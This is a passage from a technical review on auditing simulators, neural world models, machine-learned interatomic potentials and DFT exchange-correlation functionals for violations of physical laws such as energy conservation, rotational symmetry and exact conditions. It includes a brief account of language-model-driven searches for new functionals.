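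Acrobot's problem was its time step of 0.2 seconds, which is so coarse that the simulated energy drifts by about 0.36% even when every parameter is correct. At that step size, screening failed to locate even a 30% error in a mass. With steps of 0.05 seconds, it located errors of 0.1%. The ideal pendulum conserves energy exactly, but the simulator does so only approximately, so an auditor has to measure how well a correct implementation conserves it.

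The coarse step also hid a fault that came from published research. The original Acrobot paper left some terms out of its equations, and Gymnasium offers a version of Acrobot based on those equations. Comparing outputs directly showed the difference immediately, but screening whole recordings did not locate it.

All of these systems were conventional simulators with known physics. An auditor who has neither a correct simulator nor trustworthy formulas for building one can't use the method as it stands.

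### Better diagnosis without better prediction

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael then tested whether the same properties would improve neural networks. They trained 84 networks to predict Acrobot's next state, with a penalty for violating the properties weighted by λ, as in Liu and colleagues' training for monotonicity. They then fed each network's predictions back into it and counted the steps until the error passed a threshold. This took about 46 steps without the penalty. The table compares networks trained with and without the penalty.

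| λ | One-step error | Violations over a long prediction | Change in steps before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 times as large | Unchanged | −1.3 |
| 1 | 1.57 times | 17% smaller | −4.0 |
| 10 | 7.5 times | 13% smaller | −20.0 |
| 100 | 64 times | 21% smaller | −36.8 |

No penalty weight kept the predictions accurate for longer. But the violations never fell by more than 21%, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a network that obeyed the laws would predict better. The penalty applied to single steps and had little effect on the violations that built up over a hundred steps.

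Other experiments suggest that how a network uses the physics matters. In *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019) built conservation into a network and found that it generalised better than an ordinary one. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) attributes the success of such networks mainly to another assumption, that the system follows a second-order equation, in which forces determine accelerations.

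*Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares penalizing a model for violating conservation with building conservation into it, using three bodies that attract one another. With a strong penalty, the energy was off by 1.1% after 100 steps, but the penalty only delayed the failure, and after 2,000 steps the error was more than 100 times the starting energy. With built-in conservation, the energy was off by 40% after 100 steps and by about seven times its starting value after 2,000. Built-in conservation therefore limited the long-run error but did not make the predictions accurate.

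Correcting a network after training can also reduce its prediction error slightly. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, found an energy-like quantity inside networks trained on video of a pendulum. The quantity stayed nearly constant while the networks received real frames but drifted when they predicted without them. Correcting the drift reduced the prediction error by 2.9% to 3.5% in three networks, although Bao measured this on the same recordings used to find the quantity.

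Violations can be informative even when penalising them doesn't help. Among the Acrobot networks trained without a penalty, those with smaller violations tended to predict accurately for longer, with a rank correlation of 0.77. One-step error had a stronger correlation, at 0.93, but calculating it requires the correct next states, whereas an auditor can measure violations from the network's own predictions.

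Physical laws aren't always the best way to spot bad predictions, though. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) compares several checks on a simulated bouncing ball, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking for energy violations scored 0.80, but checking whether one long prediction agreed with two half-length ones scored 0.86 and required no physics. Checking momentum scored 0.50, because every bounce off a wall changes the ball's momentum even when the prediction is right.

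The size of a violation also needs to be compared with a sensible reference value. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a network that predicted a pendulum's motion with little error, but energy varied 36,000 times as much in the predicted motion as in the true motion. The true motion came from a very precise simulation, in which energy varied by only 0.0000006. The network's variation was 0.023, which is less than 0.2% of the range of about 14 that the pendulums' energies covered.

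## Forces between atoms: when a broken symmetry matters

Chemists simulate a material by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step, and repeating this up to millions of times. They usually calculate the forces with density functional theory (DFT), a slow, approximate way to solve the equations of quantum mechanics. For a cluster of 149 atoms, *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* (2026) reports about 20 seconds per step with DFT and 0.006 to 0.065 seconds with neural networks. These networks predict the total energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' types and positions.

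Two properties of the correct answer hold for every molecule and material, so an auditor can test them without running DFT. First, if nothing outside acts on the atoms, rotating them all together leaves the energy unchanged and rotates the forces by the same angle. Second, the forces are the downhill slope of the energy, which makes them conservative, meaning they do no net work when the atoms move and return to where they started.

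A network satisfies the second property automatically if it predicts only the energy and calculates the forces from the energy's derivatives. Direct-force networks predict the forces as a separate output. Skipping the derivative makes them two to three times faster, but the forces are no longer guaranteed to do zero work around a closed loop.

### A loop that creates energy

Suppose that fixed neighbours hold one atom near the origin of a plane, and that the correct force on it is (−x, −y). A direct-force network instead gives

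f(x, y) = (−x − 0.1y, −y + 0.1x).

Distances are in ångströms (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre) and energies in electronvolts (eV). The auditor moves the atom around a square with sides of 1 Å. The work along each side is the average force in the direction of travel multiplied by the side's length. This force changes linearly along the side, so one query at the midpoint gives the exact average.

| Side | Midpoint | Force along the direction of travel | Work (eV) |
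|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| (1, 1) to (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) to (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole loop | | | 0.2 |

With the network's force, the atom gains 0.2 eV on every circuit, when it should gain none. That is about five times the average kinetic energy of an atom at room temperature. For a real network, the auditor would have to query many points along each side of the circuit and show that the total energy gain exceeds the rounding and integration error.

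Another test needs no loop. Moving the atom slightly in the y direction changes the x force by −0.1 per Å, while moving it in the x direction changes the y force by +0.1. If the forces were the slope of an energy, the two numbers would be equal, because both would be the same second derivative. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, collect all such responses in a matrix J and define

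λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖,

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged and ‖ ‖ is the size of a matrix. λ is 0 for conservative forces and 1 for forces with no conservative part. In the example it is about 0.1.

Some tests would miss this fault. The benchmark *MLIP Arena* (2025) checks forces against the energy along the line between two atoms. In the example, the false part of the force is always perpendicular to the line from the origin, so a test along that line would not detect it. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) point out this limitation in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* and add a test in random directions.

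The example also passes the rotation test perfectly, because turning the atom's position about the origin turns the force by the same angle. A network can therefore satisfy either property without the other.

### Measuring a rotation error

The opposite fault is an energy that depends on direction, such as

V(x, y) = 0.5x² + 0.55y².

If the network calculates its forces from the energy V, the work around any closed loop is zero. But V is not rotationally symmetric, because it is 0.50 eV at (1, 0) and 0.55 eV at (0, 1), and a quarter turn takes one position to the other.

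The most direct way to measure this is to rotate the input in many ways, turn each output back, and see how much the results vary. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) use the standard deviation over all rotations and call it the equivariance error. A function is equivariant if its outputs turn with its inputs. In the example, the error at a distance of 1 Å is about 0.018 eV.

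Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, instead measure how fast the result starts to change as the rotation begins. With R(θ) for a turn through the angle θ, the Lie derivative of f at x is

Lf(x) = d/dθ [R(−θ) f(R(θ)x)] at θ = 0.

An energy has no direction to rotate back, so its Lie derivative is the rate at which it changes under rotation. Gruver and colleagues square the Lie derivative, average it over the data and divide by the number of outputs to get the local equivariance error.

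At a distance of 1 Å, the example's energy is 0.5 + 0.05 sin²θ, so its Lie derivative is 0.05 sin 2θ. This is zero at (1, 0), so an auditor who measured it only there would miss the fault, even though a larger rotation from that point changes the energy. If the Lie derivative is zero at every input, the function is exactly equivariant. An auditor can estimate the derivative without the weights by rotating the input slightly in each direction, with the same step-size problem as for the slope of the sine network. An auditor who has the weights can also calculate how much each layer contributes.

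Gruver and colleagues measured symmetry errors in 410 image classifiers. The more accurate classifiers tended to have smaller symmetry errors, whether or not their designers had built in any symmetry. These errors were larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on images unlike the training data.

An auditor also needs a baseline for the symmetry error, such as the model's total error. Domina and colleagues tested a network called PET (Point Edge Transformer), which learns rotational symmetry from randomly rotated training data instead of having it built in. For a typical structure, the rotation error was 10% of the network's total error for energies and 31% for directly predicted forces, so most of the error had some other cause.

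### Small rotation errors in simulated water

Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024), in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, tested whether errors from broken symmetries affect the quantities chemists want from a simulation. They trained PET on 1,593 arrangements of water molecules and measured its rotation error by comparing its predictions with averages over 150 orientations. On the test set, the rotation error in the forces was 2 meV/Å (a meV is a thousandth of an eV), compared with a total error of 17 meV/Å.

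They then simulated 512 molecules of liquid water for a nanosecond, with and without averaging the predictions over 36 orientations. Without averaging, the molecules had almost no preferred direction. The liquid's structure was essentially the same in both simulations, and the molecules moved and turned at the same speeds within statistical error. They also compared arrangements of molecules in ice that differ in energy by only about 0.3 meV per molecule. The rotation error in those differences was about 0.02 meV.

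The network did worse on a single molecule in empty space, which was unlike anything in its training data. The rotation error in the forces was 12 meV/Å, ten times as large as in the simulated liquid. The predicted forces twisted the molecule although nothing was near it, so the axis of its spin slowly drifted. This fits Gruver and colleagues' finding that learned symmetry weakens on unfamiliar data. Langer and colleagues warn that no amount of testing can rule out an input where the error is much larger.

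Small rotation errors can also matter when other software assumes there are none. *Orb-v3* (Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues, 2025) used a network without built-in rotational symmetry to predict how well crystals conduct heat. The conductivity program could save time by using the crystal's symmetry to skip some force predictions, but this shortcut raised the error from 0.22 to 0.87. After the researchers added a training penalty on what is essentially the Lie derivative of the energy, the shortcut raised the error only from 0.23 to 0.37.

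In one of titanium's crystal structures, the forces on the atoms cancel because of symmetry, but the balance is unstable. An exactly symmetric network leaves the atoms in place. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, found that a large PET network's slight asymmetry moved the atoms into a more stable structure. The researchers consider this harmless and possibly useful, but it can cause problems for programs that classify crystals by symmetry.

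How often crystals lose their symmetry depends on the tolerance. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues let the atoms in 256,963 crystals settle into stable positions. With forces calculated from the energy, 70% of the crystals still had their original symmetry at a tolerance of 0.01 Å, and 88% at 0.1 Å. With direct forces, the figures were 16% and 81%, so most of the lost symmetry came from tiny displacements.

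### Forces that heat the simulation

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti studied energy conservation in four direct-force networks. They moved one water molecule around a closed path inside liquid water and also ran simulations in which the total energy should stay constant.

| Network | λ | Work around the loop | Heating in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET, direct forces | 0.004 | 132 meV | About 7 °C per picosecond |
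| Orb-v2 | 0.015 | 15 meV | About ten times faster |
| EquiformerV2 | 0.017 | −241 meV | Similar to PET |
| SOAP-BPNN, direct forces | 0.032 | −410 meV | Far faster than PET |

A picosecond is a trillionth of a second, and useful simulations often last a thousand times longer. When networks calculated the forces from the energy, the forces did no net work around the loop and the simulations showed no steady heating.

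The total around the loop did not predict the heating well. Orb-v2 had the smallest total but heated the water ten times as fast as PET, probably because gains and losses along that path nearly cancelled. Ranking the models by λ worked better, although it misplaced EquiformerV2. The loop test for EquiformerV2 used a larger version of the network than the other tests. An auditor should therefore test many loops, or calculate λ for many arrangements of atoms.

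Simulation programs can remove excess heat with a thermostat, but this mostly hides the fault. One thermostat kept the average temperature of the Orb-v2 water within about 1 °C of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 °C too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 °C too cold. A strong thermostat acting on each atom separately corrected the temperatures, but in the PET simulation it slowed the molecules' diffusion about fivefold.

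Direct forces can also prevent atoms from settling, because they may keep pushing the atoms around a loop. Under strict criteria, the direct-force network Orb-v2 found a stable arrangement of liquid water in 9% of attempts, compared with 83% and 88% for two networks with conservative forces. PET, a more accurate direct-force network, succeeded in 52% of attempts, close to the 58% for its conservative version.

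Rotation errors and non-conservative forces differ mainly in whether their effects build up. PET's rotation error in Langer and colleagues' simulations arose because its energy depended slightly on direction, but the simulation still conserved that energy. The work done by non-conservative forces, however, accumulates with every step. Rotational symmetry is also easier to restore, by averaging over orientations, and easier to teach, by adding rotated copies of the training data. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues know of no similarly simple way to teach conservation by adding examples.

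### Which tests predict a successful simulation?

Ordinary test error can miss these faults. In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of the eSEN network, changing one design choice at a time. They then ran 81 simulations of pure metals and seven of organic molecules, each for 100 picoseconds.

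| Version of eSEN | Force error on inorganic test data (meV/Å) | Energy conserved in simulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.96 | Yes |
| Direct forces | 43.62 | No |
| Limited number of neighbours per atom | 44.11 | No |

The direct-force version had the lowest error of the three. The third version calculates forces from the energy, but the energy jumps whenever one atom replaces another on a list of nearest neighbours. λ would usually not reveal these jumps, since it describes one arrangement at a time and few arrangements lie exactly at a jump. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) describes the same problem in another network, which conserved energy once its list of neighbours changed smoothly.

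Fu and colleagues found that test error was a better guide to how well networks predicted vibrations and heat conduction among those that conserved energy. This suggests checking first whether networks conserve energy, then ranking those that pass by test error. Training matters as well as design. In *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026), the energy drifted more than a hundred times as fast with a partly trained network as with a fully trained one of the same design.

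Hänseroth and Dreßler ran the broadest audit, with 14 tests on 64 current networks. The tests use only predicted energies, forces and stresses (a stress describes how the material pushes on the box around it). Each test converts the size of the violation, d, into a score exp(−d/s), where s is a fixed scale, so a score of 1 means no violation. The overall score, which ranged from 0.95 to 0.01, is the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores).

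In a geometric mean, one very low score can outweigh all the others. The network PET-OAM-XL scored 0.000 on rotation and 0.11 overall, but without the rotation test its overall score would have been about 0.76. Yet a PET-OAM network was the best at predicting heat conduction among five leading networks that Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues compared. Hänseroth and Dreßler chose the geometric mean so that a serious failure would show, but they also recommend reporting each test separately.

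Their best evidence that such tests predict success comes from a network called MACE, which they retrained in three ways on 572 calculations for one material, molybdenum disulfide. The simplest method, which left all the weights free to change, gave the lowest force error of the three but an overall score of 0.04, compared with 0.88 and 0.99 for the other two and 0.91 for the original network. They then used all four networks to simulate a sulfur crystal at 300 kelvin, about room temperature. With the lowest-error network, the simulated crystal heated to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps, and the simulation broke down at step 140. The simulations with the other three networks completed all 10,000 steps.

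The failed network still passed the tests for rotation and conservative forces almost perfectly, because MACE has both properties built in. It failed other tests, such as the one that checks whether the three-way interaction between atoms fades as one of them moves away. An auditor who checked only those two properties would have approved it. This was a single experiment with four networks, so it can't show how often the tests would give a false alarm.

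The study of the 149-atom cluster, made of cadmium selenide coated with chloride, supports the same caution, because ranking five networks by test error did not predict which would be stable. NequIP ran for a nanosecond without further training, MACE needed 34 more training examples, and Allegro was still unstable after 95, although all three have rotational symmetry built in. Passing every test is not enough either, since the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple textbook formula, scored 0.99 in Hänseroth and Dreßler's audit but describes real materials poorly.

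### Building the properties in

Building a property into the network rules out violations at every input, including those no auditor would think to try. It also means the network doesn't have to learn the property. Gruver and colleagues found that image classifiers learn symmetry well, but they still see great value in building rotational symmetry into networks for molecules, because users need exact symmetry and predictions beyond the training data.

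The argument against is mostly about speed. The table compares three networks from Rhodes and colleagues' report on a system of 1,000 atoms.

| Network | Rotation built in? | Forces from the energy? | Steps per second | Heat-conduction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orb-v3, fastest version | No | No | 217 | 0.47 |
| Orb-v3, conservative version | No | Yes | 28 | 0.22 |
| MACE-MPA-0 | Yes | Yes | 21 | 0.41 |

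The fastest Orb-v3 is ten times as fast as MACE and only slightly less accurate on this measure. The conservative Orb-v3 is more accurate than either. However, the networks had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design.

Leaving rotational symmetry out of a network's design can also improve accuracy. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues compared their PET with eSEN, which has the symmetry built in, on a set of molecules. PET had lower energy errors in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. They are less favourable to predicting forces directly, because networks that do this often perform worse in practice than their test errors suggest. PET-OAM and the conservative Orb-v3 both learn rotational symmetry from data but calculate the forces from the energy.

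To keep most of the speed of direct forces, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti trained one network to predict both direct and conservative forces. They used the direct forces at most steps and applied a correction from the conservative forces at every eighth step. The results were essentially the same as with conservative forces throughout, and the simulation was only about 20% slower than with direct forces alone. The simulation became unstable when they applied the correction only at every sixteenth step.

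A built-in property is still worth checking because the code may not fully enforce it. Meta designed its *UMA* (2025) networks to preserve rotation, but they scored only 0.65 to 0.91 on Hänseroth and Dreßler's rotation test. Low-precision arithmetic may explain some of the shortfall. On a test of mirror symmetry, which the design does not enforce, they scored 0.13 to 0.18. Another network, M3GNet, gave different answers when the same crystal was described with a skewed repeating unit. Hänseroth and Dreßler suspect that the cause is the code that lists each atom's neighbours.

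Later changes to a network can also break a property. *ILMlip* (2026) used the same 14 tests and found that an averaged version of one network failed a stress test that the single network had passed. Auditors should therefore test the version that people will use. The full set of tests took a median of 24 minutes per network on one workstation.

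## Electron energies: formulas and networks under the same exact conditions

The networks in the previous section mostly learned from DFT calculations. DFT depends on a function that nobody can write down exactly, so physicists have approximated it with hundreds of formulas and, more recently, with neural networks. Physicists have also proved that the true function must have certain properties, known as exact conditions. Researchers can therefore test both the formulas and the networks against these conditions.

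### The unknown part of the energy

An exact quantum calculation has to describe all the electrons jointly, which quickly becomes impossible as their number grows. DFT instead uses the electron density n(r), the average number of electrons per unit volume at point r. Hohenberg and Kohn proved in 1964 that the density of a system in its lowest-energy state determines the external potential acting on the electrons, up to a constant, and therefore the energy. On a lattice the theorem can fail, but Marques, D'Amico and Pittalis (2026) proved in *AI-assisted formal proofs for static and time-dependent density functional theory on lattices* that, for a broad class of models, it fails only for exceptional potentials. The theorem shows that a rule for getting the energy from the density exists, but doesn't provide it.

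DFT programs calculate the largest parts of the energy directly. What remains is the exchange-correlation energy, E_xc, which *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025) describes as a smaller but crucial contribution from quantum effects among many electrons. Exchange arises because electrons are identical, and correlation from the other ways in which they avoid one another. The rule that turns a whole density into this one number is the exchange-correlation functional. Most approximations have the form

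E_xc[n] = ∫ n(r) ε_xc(r) dr,

where ε_xc is an energy per electron that the program calculates from the density at r, its gradient and sometimes a few other local quantities. The unknown part is then an ordinary function of a few numbers, and either a formula or a network can take its place.

Two of those numbers are r_s, which is large where the density is low, and s, which measures how steeply the density changes. Developers often write the exchange part as a factor F_x multiplied by the exchange energy of a uniform electron gas with the same density. Three of the exact conditions are:

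| Condition | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spin symmetry | ε_xc(n↑, n↓) = ε_xc(n↓, n↑) | Swapping the labels of the two electron spins changes nothing |
| Uniform-gas limit | F_x = 1 when s = 0 | A uniform density must give the uniform gas's energy |
| Non-positive correlation | E_c[n] ≤ 0 | By avoiding one another, electrons can only lower the energy |

With a short formula, some conditions are easy to check by eye. The exchange part of PBE, a widely used functional, is

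F_x(s) = 1 + 0.804 − 0.804/(1 + 0.273s²).

PBE's exchange enhancement factor equals 1 at s = 0 and never exceeds 1.804, so PBE also obeys the Lieb–Oxford bound, an upper limit on exchange. The correlation part is much harder to check because its standard code has more than 300 operations.

### Conditions on totals and conditions at points

The condition E_c ≤ 0 applies to the total for a whole density. Developers usually enforce the stronger condition that ε_c ≤ 0 at every point, which is sufficient but not necessary. If half the electrons contribute −0.03 units each and the other half +0.01, the average is −0.01, so the total is still negative.

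Pederson and Burke (2023) point out in *The difference between molecules and materials* that adding the term C∇²(n^⅔)/n to ε_c, for any constant C, doesn't change the total correlation energy of any density, because the term's positive and negative contributions cancel. But if C is large enough, the new ε_c violates the pointwise condition. A violation at a point may therefore come only from how the functional is written. It needs a second check against the real property, as did the spurious counterexamples that Clarke and colleagues found in simplified chip designs.

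### Solvers on written-out functionals

*Towards Verifying Exact Conditions for Implementations of Density Functional Approximations* (Helal, Tao and colleagues, 2024) presents XCVerifier, a tool built to prove the pointwise conditions. It translates a functional's code from Libxc, a library of more than 500 functionals, into a logical formula and computes any derivatives symbolically. It then uses a solver to search for a counterexample within set ranges, such as r_s between 0.0001 and 5 and s between 0 and 5.

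The solver, dReal, can handle exponentials and logarithms, which Błądek and Krawiec had to leave out of their formulas. It does so by loosening the query slightly. If the loosened query has no solution, neither does the original, so the proof is sound. If dReal returns a solution, it may be a false alarm that satisfies only the loosened query. XCVerifier therefore checks the original condition at that input and reports "inconclusive" if the condition holds there.

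For most combinations of functional and condition, dReal returned no answer for the full range after 24 hours. XCVerifier therefore cuts each input's range in half and checks each part separately, much as branch and bound does with networks. It allows two hours per query and stops splitting when the parts are very small. Helal and colleagues tested five functionals on seven conditions, and 31 of the 35 combinations were applicable.

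| Functional | Proved | Counterexample found | Proved for part of the range | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VWN RPA | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AM05 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| PBE | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| LYP | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| SCAN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 7 | 11 |

VWN RPA, the simplest of the five, doesn't use the gradient. SCAN has more than 1,000 operations, and dReal could not determine whether its correlation energy is ever positive, even when Helal and colleagues made the range 32 times smaller. Yet SCAN's developers designed it to meet all 17 conditions known for functionals of its type. The lack of an answer reflects the solver's limits and is not evidence of a fault in SCAN.

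Two of the six counterexamples, one for PBE and one for LYP, concern a condition that physicists have only conjectured. If the conjecture is false, the true functional violates the condition too. Another condition involves a limit as r_s goes to infinity, which XCVerifier replaces with the value at r_s = 100, so a proof shows only that the substitute condition holds.

Pederson and Burke had already checked these conditions on a fine grid of inputs, and their results were consistent with XCVerifier's wherever both methods gave an answer. They also tried to prove by hand that PBE meets one condition, a form of monotonicity in r_s. Their printed derivation adds a term that should be subtracted under the quotient rule, and the argument fails with the correct sign. The grid search found no violation of this condition, but XCVerifier could prove it for less than a third of the range, so for most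 inputs the only evidence that PBE meets it comes from sampling.

### A violation that may never matter

LYP's correlation energy per electron is positive at some inputs where s is about 1.7 or more. To test whether this breaks the exact condition, Pederson and Burke constructed a two-electron density with s around 2 throughout its interior. LYP gives it a correlation energy of +0.085 hartree, or about 2.3 eV, which is impossible. PBE gives −0.021 hartree.

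This counterexample is valid, but its density is a smooth series of ripples unlike that of any atom. In real atoms and molecules, values of s above 2 occur mostly in the outer fringes, which contribute little to the energy. Pederson and Burke conjecture that LYP never gives a positive correlation energy for a realistic density, and chemists have used LYP successfully in more than 100,000 applications. An auditor who reported only that LYP violates the condition would be right, but a chemist would also need to know that the violation requires an artificial density.

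### What a search produced when violations cost nothing

In *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals*, Duston, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model search for better functionals. The model proposed each change to a functional and wrote the code for it. A program then fitted the constants to chemical data, and the model recorded why the change succeeded or failed. The search started from ωB97M-V, one of the most accurate functionals of its kind, and ran for about 400 rounds.

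Duston and colleagues ran four numerical checks on each candidate and multiplied its score by 0.9 for every failure, so a candidate with one failure needed a 10% lower error to match one with none. They also ran the search without these penalties. The last column shows how badly the best functional from that search failed.

| Check | Test inputs | Tolerance | Violation without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
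| Spin symmetry | Points in an oxygen molecule | 0.00001 hartree | 0.0035 hartree |
| Uniform-gas limit | Four uniform densities | 0.5% | 1.67% |
| Exchange factor unchanged when the density is stretched or squeezed | A water molecule at three scales | 0.0001 hartree | 0.0122 hartree |
| Same energies on a finer grid | 18 atomization energies | 0.015 kcal/mol | 0.100 kcal/mol |

The fourth check is for numerical stability, not a law of physics. It matters because programs calculate the integral for E_xc by adding up values on a grid of points.

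The spin violation came from a term equal to −0.174 times the difference between the two spin densities, divided by their sum. Swapping the spins reverses the term's sign. Duston and colleagues explain that the search kept the term because it reduced the training error on molecules with unpaired electrons, such as oxygen. Chemistry programs conventionally label the more numerous spin "up", so the training data probably contained few or no swapped cases. The resistor data with 2 ohms always in the second position also lacked swapped cases.

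The uniform-gas violation came from a two-unit neural layer that the language model had put inside the formula. In ωB97M-V, exchange is a polynomial whose variables are all zero in a uniform gas, which leaves only the correct constant. The constant is 0.85 because a separate calculation supplies the other 15% of short-range exchange. The new units gave a nonzero output even when their inputs were zero, which shifted the result.

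There is a simple remedy for such a shift. *Machine-Learning-Based Exchange-Correlation Functional with Physical Asymptotic Constraints* (2021) subtracts the network's own output at the limit and adds the correct value:

F(x) = N(x) − N(x₀) + F₀.

Here N is the network, x₀ is the input at the limit and F₀ is the known answer. At x₀ the two network terms cancel exactly for any weights.

The search with the three physical checks, which penalized breaking the conditions, found the functional with the lowest error. Its error was 3.70 kcal/mol on the validation and test data together, compared with 3.81 for the best functional from the search without penalties, 3.83 for the best from the search with all four checks, and 4.07 for ωB97M-V. These are the best functionals from only a few searches, so they don't show that the checks caused the improvement. The researchers calculated all the errors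 using densities from ωB97M-V, and the figures may change when each functional produces its own.

The functional that passed all four checks still violates the uniform-gas limit slightly. Its exchange part contains an extra factor close to 1, which causes an error below the 0.5% tolerance. The checks also cover very few inputs. For spin symmetry, an auditor with the formula could swap n↑ and n↓ algebraically, which would show whether the symmetry holds for every density.

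Adhikari, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development*, ran another language-model search but gave it less freedom to break the conditions. They started from r2SCAN, which meets 16 of SCAN's 17 conditions, and multiplied every correction by a factor that is zero where there is a single electron orbital or the density varies slowly, so that the new functional matches r2SCAN exactly in those cases. A program checked the other conditions and gave any candidate that failed a score of 1,000 × (1 + the number of violations), where lower is better and r2SCAN scores −1. The search could therefore use failing candidates as guidance but could not select one as the best. Of the 1,408 forms whose constants the program tried to fit, all but nine had values that passed.

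### Networks that learn the conditions from data

A network's developer can also express a condition as training data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind did this in 2021 with DM21, a neural functional trained on chemical reactions and on artificial systems with fractional charges and spins. No isolated atom has half an electron, but when two hydrogen nuclei share one electron and move far apart, each has half of it on average.

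The true energy follows a straight line between whole numbers of electrons:

E(N + δ) = (1 − δ)E(N) + δE(N + 1), for δ between 0 and 1.

A hydrogen nucleus has an electronic energy of 0 without an electron and −0.5 hartree with one. With half an electron, the energy must be −0.25 hartree. The condition therefore provides labels for every fraction of an electron between zero and one from two known energies, as symmetry turned one resistor measurement into two. The spin condition also provides labels, since it requires a hydrogen atom whose electron is half spin-up and half spin-down to still have an energy of −0.5 hartree.

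Such data address a weakness that many functionals share, but they don't guarantee the condition, and neither did the relabelled records that Ma and colleagues tested. An auditor would therefore have to test the condition on new atoms and fractions, with a tolerance for the small errors that remain.

### Networks that can't break the conditions

*Constraint-aware functional cloning for stable and transferable machine-learned density functional theory* (Navarro-Rodríguez, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compares a network that has conditions built into its design with one that lacks them. Both networks learned to copy PBE, so the researchers knew the correct output at every input. Because PBE already satisfies the conditions, any benefit must come from making them impossible to break.

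Their networks have three hidden layers of 16 neurons. For exchange, the constrained version computes

F_x = 1 + I(g(s) · N(s)), where I(z) = 1.804/(1 + 0.804e^(−z)) − 1.

N is the network's raw output, and g(s) is a function that is zero at s = 0. Two conditions follow without looking at the weights:

- At s = 0 the product g · N is zero. Since I(0) = 1.804/1.804 − 1 = 0, F_x is exactly 1.
- For any z, I(z) lies between −1 and 0.804. F_x therefore lies between 0 and 1.804.

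The correlation network has a similar wrapper that keeps its factor between 0 and 2. This factor multiplies the correlation energy of a uniform gas, which is never positive, so the product is never positive either. Spin enters only through (1 + ζ)^(4/3) + (1 − ζ)^(4/3), where ζ is the difference between the spin densities divided by their sum. Swapping the spins turns ζ into −ζ and leaves this expression unchanged. A few lines of algebra prove all three conditions in the first table for every input, including non-positive correlation, which dReal could not settle for SCAN.

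Not every limit in the wrapper is a law. Navarro-Rodríguez and colleagues chose the upper limit of 2 on correlation only to keep the network from giving extreme values. Physicists have also proved a tighter limit on exchange, 1.5765, but the researchers kept 1.804 because PBE uses it. A network can therefore satisfy the built-in exchange limit and still exceed the tightest one known.

The training inputs were points from the PBE densities of small molecules, sampled more often from regions that contribute more to the energy. The researchers then used the networks in full DFT calculations, where the functional helps determine the density and the density supplies the functional's next inputs. A good fit at fixed points is therefore not enough, because a small error can lead the calculation to inputs that the training data didn't cover.

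In these calculations on molecules, the constrained networks reproduced PBE more accurately than the unconstrained ones. They were also better starting points for later training on more accurate energies. For metals, oxides and other solids, networks trained only on molecules predicted atomic spacing and stiffness close to PBE's values. Even constrained networks with random weights gave reasonable results for solids. The experiment shows that built-in conditions help a network reproduce PBE, but not that they would make it more accurate than PBE.

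### Do the conditions improve accuracy?

The true functional has about twenty known mathematical properties. Kaplan, Levy and Perdew (2022) argue in *Predictive Power of the Exact Constraints and Appropriate Norms* that functionals that satisfy more of these properties are more predictive across the wide range of possible systems. They warn that a functional fitted to molecules may fail on systems unlike those in its training data.

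Pederson and Burke agree that the conditions are useful but think that enforcing them at every point is typically excessive. Many functionals fitted to molecules were designed without the conditions, yet satisfy them for realistic densities. For example, B3LYP, which contains LYP, has non-positive correlation wherever s is below 2.13. When developers force such functionals to obey many conditions at every point, their accuracy on molecules falls to about that of functionals built without molecular data. Pederson and Burke think enforcement helps most with solids, because accurate data on them are scarce. They also note that SCAN tends to outperform the fitted functionals on a set of artificial molecules that none of them were fitted to.

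*COACH* (Liang and Head-Gordon, 2026) tried to combine the two approaches. It enforced conditions where doing so did not worsen chemical predictions, and fitted the remaining freedom to data. The error in the table is an average over many benchmarks, relative to the errors of some of the best comparable functionals.

| Functional | Conditions fully met, of 17 | Fully or partly met | Relative error |
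|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 17 | 17 | Not compared |
| COACH | 7 | 12 | 0.93 |
| ωB97M-V | 4 | 9 | 1.07 |
| CF22D | 3 | 5 | 1.30 |

Among the three functionals with a listed error, those that meet more conditions are also more accurate, but Liang and Head-Gordon caution that meeting more conditions does not guarantee better accuracy. COACH also has 73 fitted linear constants, compared with 12 for ωB97M-V, and more varied training data, either of which could explain its lower error. The benchmarks in the table were also used to develop COACH. On new benchmarks, it still did better than the best competitor in most cases.

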